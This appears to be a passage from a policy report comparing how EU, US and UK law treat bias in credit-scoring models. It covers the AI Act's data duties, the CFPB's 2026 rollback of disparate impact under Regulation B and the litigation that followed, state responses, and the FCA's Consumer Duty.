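Under the Act, the provider of a credit model must keep monitoring it after release. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to spot any need for immediate correction. Providers must also report any "serious incident" to the authorities, which includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A bank whose monitoring uncovered unlawful discrimination might therefore have to report it.

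Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider if they find a serious problem. They must ensure that the data they feed into the system are relevant and representative, as far as they control those data. Banks can meet some of these duties by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

Two parts of the Act deal with feedback loops. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. A lender that retrains once a year on its own approvals could argue that its model doesn't "continue to learn". That argument is weaker under Article 10, whose duty to examine data for bias applies especially where outputs influence inputs for future operations. An example would be the lender that stopped approving people paid weekly and so never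 found out that they repay.

The Act sets no minimum approval ratio and does not prescribe either equal opportunity or predictive parity. The test of outcomes comes from discrimination law, which already applies to lenders. EU directives on race and sex prohibit indirect discrimination in services, meaning a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A European lender can therefore lose a discrimination case despite having excellent data. From December 2027, it can also breach the AI Act even if its outcomes are equal across groups.

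### Disparate impact as a test of outcomes

In the United States, a disparate impact claim begins with the outcome and reaches the data only later. It has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The example lender's approval ratio of 0.75 would be a start.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, for instance that the features in its model predict default.
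3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with less harm, such as an equally accurate model that wrongly refuses fewer of B's good applicants.

A lender with very poor data faces no such claim if its decisions don't disadvantage a protected group. Federal agencies likewise used to describe data problems as a cause of unlawful results. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) listed unrepresentative datasets, historical bias and errors among the possible sources of discrimination by automated systems, but didn't create a separate duty to clean the data.

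One old federal duty does apply to data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. This helps someone whose file contains a stranger's default, but it doesn't address accurate files that are nearly empty or datasets with too few people from one group.

### The CFPB rule of April 2026

Regulation B, a federal rule, sets out how lenders must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). From 1977, it recognised the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes the test from 21 July. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes the rule as largely unchanged from the bureau's November 2025 proposal.

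The bureau relied mainly on the wording of the Act. It concluded that on the "best reading" ECOA prohibits intentional discrimination and does not authorise claims based on effects alone. It saw no need to consider the Act's purpose because it thought the wording settled the matter.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, sets out the critics' reply. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. According to the complaint, the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and a Senate report cited *Griggs* when Congress expanded ECOA in 1976. Congress also failed to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

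The failed bills are weak evidence, because bills fail for many reasons. The Senate report is better evidence of what Congress intended, but judges who look only at a statute's text may give it little weight. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

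The critics also complain that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and relied on speculation instead of evidence of a problem with the old rule. They allege that the bureau acknowledged that the changes are likely to increase credit discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) noted in a press release that most comments opposed the changes, which the bureau also acknowledged.

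Liability under Regulation B now depends on intention. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The earlier postcode-only model, which approved far more of group A than of group B, would probably be lawful if the lender had chosen postcodes only because they predicted repayment.

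The word "advantaging" may cause trouble for lenders who want to narrow a gap. Suppose a lender's model uses years at the current address instead of years in the current job, because the two predict repayment equally well and the first leads to more approvals in B. A critic could say the lender applied a neutral criterion intending to advantage B. The lender could answer that it was only avoiding needless refusals and that it judges every applicant by the same standard. Until a court decides, searching for a less discriminatory model involves some legal risk, though less than setting separate thresholds.

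The bureau narrowed two other protections at the same time. The ban on discouraging people from applying because of a protected characteristic now covers only statements, so a lender's decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count by themselves. This weakens protection for people who never apply, whom output assessment also misses. For-profit lenders may also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit programme.

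### Court challenges

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it has applied to lenders since July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). This is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to bring the case. Both cases are at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether the bureau acted lawfully. If a court strikes the rule down, ECOA protects lenders from liability for what they did in good faith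 while following it.

Two of the plaintiffs in Washington, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lending models for bias. They claim that lenders cut back on their services in response to the rule. They have an interest in saying so, but it's plausible. If it is true, much American output assessment existed because gaps in outcomes could cost lenders money under the law, and voluntary monitoring may shrink as the legal risk does.

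### The Federal Trade Commission and the bank supervisors

The rule followed an executive order of April 2025, in which President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed disparate impact from its examination manual that August and now looks only for evidence of different treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025), a notice from a bankers' association. The OCC also removed references to it. Supervisors' 2026 guidance on model risk is no substitute, because it concerns losses to the bank.

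The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that aren't banks, announced on 7 August 2026 that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims. It also modified the compliance obligations in three earlier settlements, as Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports. The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA.

The FTC explains its objections to disparate-impact claims in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It says it never had the legal authority to bring them. It also argues that almost every policy affects groups differently, so enforcers can choose whom to pursue, and that a firm can reliably avoid liability only by balancing its results by race, which the commission considers discrimination in itself. Finally, it objects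 to the statistics, calling BISG "dodgy" and describing the four-fifths rule as suspect.

BISG infers race from surnames and addresses and misclassifies many people, so the objection to it has some support. But these errors are a better reason to ask applicants about their race than to stop comparing groups.

The argument about racial balancing is less convincing for lending models. A lender can often reduce a gap by choosing between equally accurate models or by adding better information, and the third step of a claim requires only alternatives that serve the lender's purpose. The commission replies that the business-necessity defence gives firms little protection in practice. But its sources mostly concern hiring and housing, where a firm can't compare hundreds of alternatives on past data as a lender can.

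The commission also argues that ordinary discrimination claims are enough, since judges are used to seeing through neutral excuses. That may be true when a lender is hiding intentional discrimination, but most of the dataset bias described so far involves no bad intention. Thin credit files and outdated records can lead the example lender to refuse B's applicants even if nobody there wants that, and a rule against intentional discrimination hardly covers such cases.

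Output figures still matter when intent is in question. To decide whether an outwardly neutral policy has a discriminatory purpose, US courts consider its effects along with other evidence, such as its history. If a lender's staff had discussed keeping B's approvals low, its approval ratio would count as evidence against it.

### What survives in housing and state law

Mortgages are a partial exception. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate impact claims. A campaign group quoted in *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill, says the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own rule on such claims and has cut its fair housing staff by 65%. Repealing the rule would not overturn the Court's decision, so private claims would remain possible even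 if the government brought none.

States have their own discrimination laws. In September 2026 the attorneys general of fourteen states, including New York, California and Illinois, stated that disparate impact remains enforceable. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed, or change state law by memorandum. Massachusetts had already acted on this view when it settled with Earnest in 2025.

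State laws could still impose disparate-impact liability if courts ruled only that ECOA's wording doesn't support it. But the FTC makes a broader constitutional argument that a government may not push firms into decisions based on race. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, state disparate-impact laws could be struck down too.

California has gone furthest in replacing federal supervision. Its Fair Lending Examination Act, introduced as AB 801, requires the state's financial regulator to examine lenders for discrimination at least every four years. The June 2026 version covered all the activities of state-regulated banks, credit unions and mortgage companies, but the bill's author, Mia Bonta, promised to limit it to mortgages. She also agreed to change which laws it cites, because the civil rights act named in the bill covers only intentional discrimination, while the state's housing law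 also covers discriminatory effects.

Banks and credit unions opposed the bill. The bankers' associations argued that it would duplicate existing examinations and take staff away from serving customers, especially at small banks. The Assembly approved the bill 60 to 11 in its final vote on 26 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB801* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it around the start of October, National Mortgage News (2026) reports.

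The great advantage of regular examinations is that they don't depend on a refused applicant suspecting discrimination and suing. But in the four years between examinations, the example lender would make 480,000 decisions, probably with several versions of its model. The examiners' findings are also confidential, at least under the June version, so applicants and researchers would learn little from them.

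### The UK: outcomes first

Britain has no equivalent of Article 10. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has applied to products on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must monitor those outcomes, check whether some groups of customers do worse than others, and act if they find a problem. A firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

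The FCA's guidance on the Consumer Duty warns against using algorithms in ways that embed or amplify bias and lead to systematically worse outcomes for some groups, unless the firm can justify the difference objectively. A firm can't defend a harmful model by showing that its data is unbiased, and the guidance doesn't treat biased data as a breach if customers come to no harm.

The Equality Act 2010 adds a test for indirect discrimination much like the EU's. A lender discriminates indirectly if a neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Parliament made an exception for age, which financial firms may use to assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. Individuals can sue, but someone refused a loan rarely has the data on other applicants needed to show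 that a practice disadvantages a group.

UK data protection law lets firms process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards. This provision resembles Article 4a, but its main purpose is monitoring. British firms don't have to collect ethnicity data.

The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk call for data that are representative and free from inappropriate bias. Because only "inappropriate" bias is ruled out, banks can keep real differences in risk in their data. The principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and they deal more with the soundness of the bank than with fairness to applicants.

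In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this reliance on general rules. It said the "wait-and-see" approach of the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Its concerns included credit and insurance decisions that customers can't understand, and the exclusion of disadvantaged people. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers must understand about the systems they are responsible for.

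The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had already argued against AI-specific rules in late 2025, saying that the technology changes every few months, too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A week after the committee's report, the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI might change retail finance over the longer term. Davis's argument for managing bias fits the FCA's approach.

A general duty on outcomes answers part of the criticism, because it doesn't go out of date when lenders move from regression to neural networks. But the committee also wanted firms to know what counts as enough. A British lender with an approval ratio of 0.75 can't find out from the Consumer Duty whether that ratio is acceptable, which measure it should have used, or how hard it must look for a better model.

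### What two kinds of firm would face

One lender might test its decisions carefully but do little to its data, while another might clean its data but rarely check its decisions.

| | Tests outputs, neglects data | Cleans data, neglects outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Breaches Article 10, even if its outcomes are even | Breaches the monitoring duties, even if its data are excellent |
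| UK | Can comply, if it acts on what it finds | Fails to monitor outcomes as the Consumer Duty requires |
| US, under ECOA | Generally lawful without discriminatory intent | Generally lawful without discriminatory intent |
| US mortgages, and states that ban disparate impact | Can find a gap early, but must justify or reduce it | May be liable for a gap it never measured |

In Europe, the first lender could probably correct its shortcomings more easily than the table suggests, because it would already know which groups its model serves badly and therefore where to look in its files. The second would have to build a monitoring system and, in some cases, collect sensitive data it has never held. Neither can know yet how strictly authorities will interpret "to the best extent possible", because nobody has enforced it against a lender.

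In Britain, the first lender may have to improve its data after all if its tests show that B's good applicants do badly because their credit files are thin. The lender can't find out which of them would repay by moving a threshold, and it must still act on a bad outcome when the cause lies in the records.

American law gives lenders a reason to hesitate before testing for disparities, because the results could become evidence in a claim under state or housing law. A federal privilege protects some self-tests, but only those that produce new information, such as sending out paired testers. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files. However, a mortgage lender that stops testing loses the chance to fix a disparity and could still be liable for it, even if it did not know the disparity existed.

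The remedies also carry different legal risks in America. A lender could face a challenge over reweighing, as well as over separate thresholds. Reweighing uses each past borrower's group to change the model, so it may look like an attempt to favor one group. Correcting wrong records and adding rent payments to every applicant's file do not raise this problem, because the lender does the same for everyone and can defend the change as better prediction.
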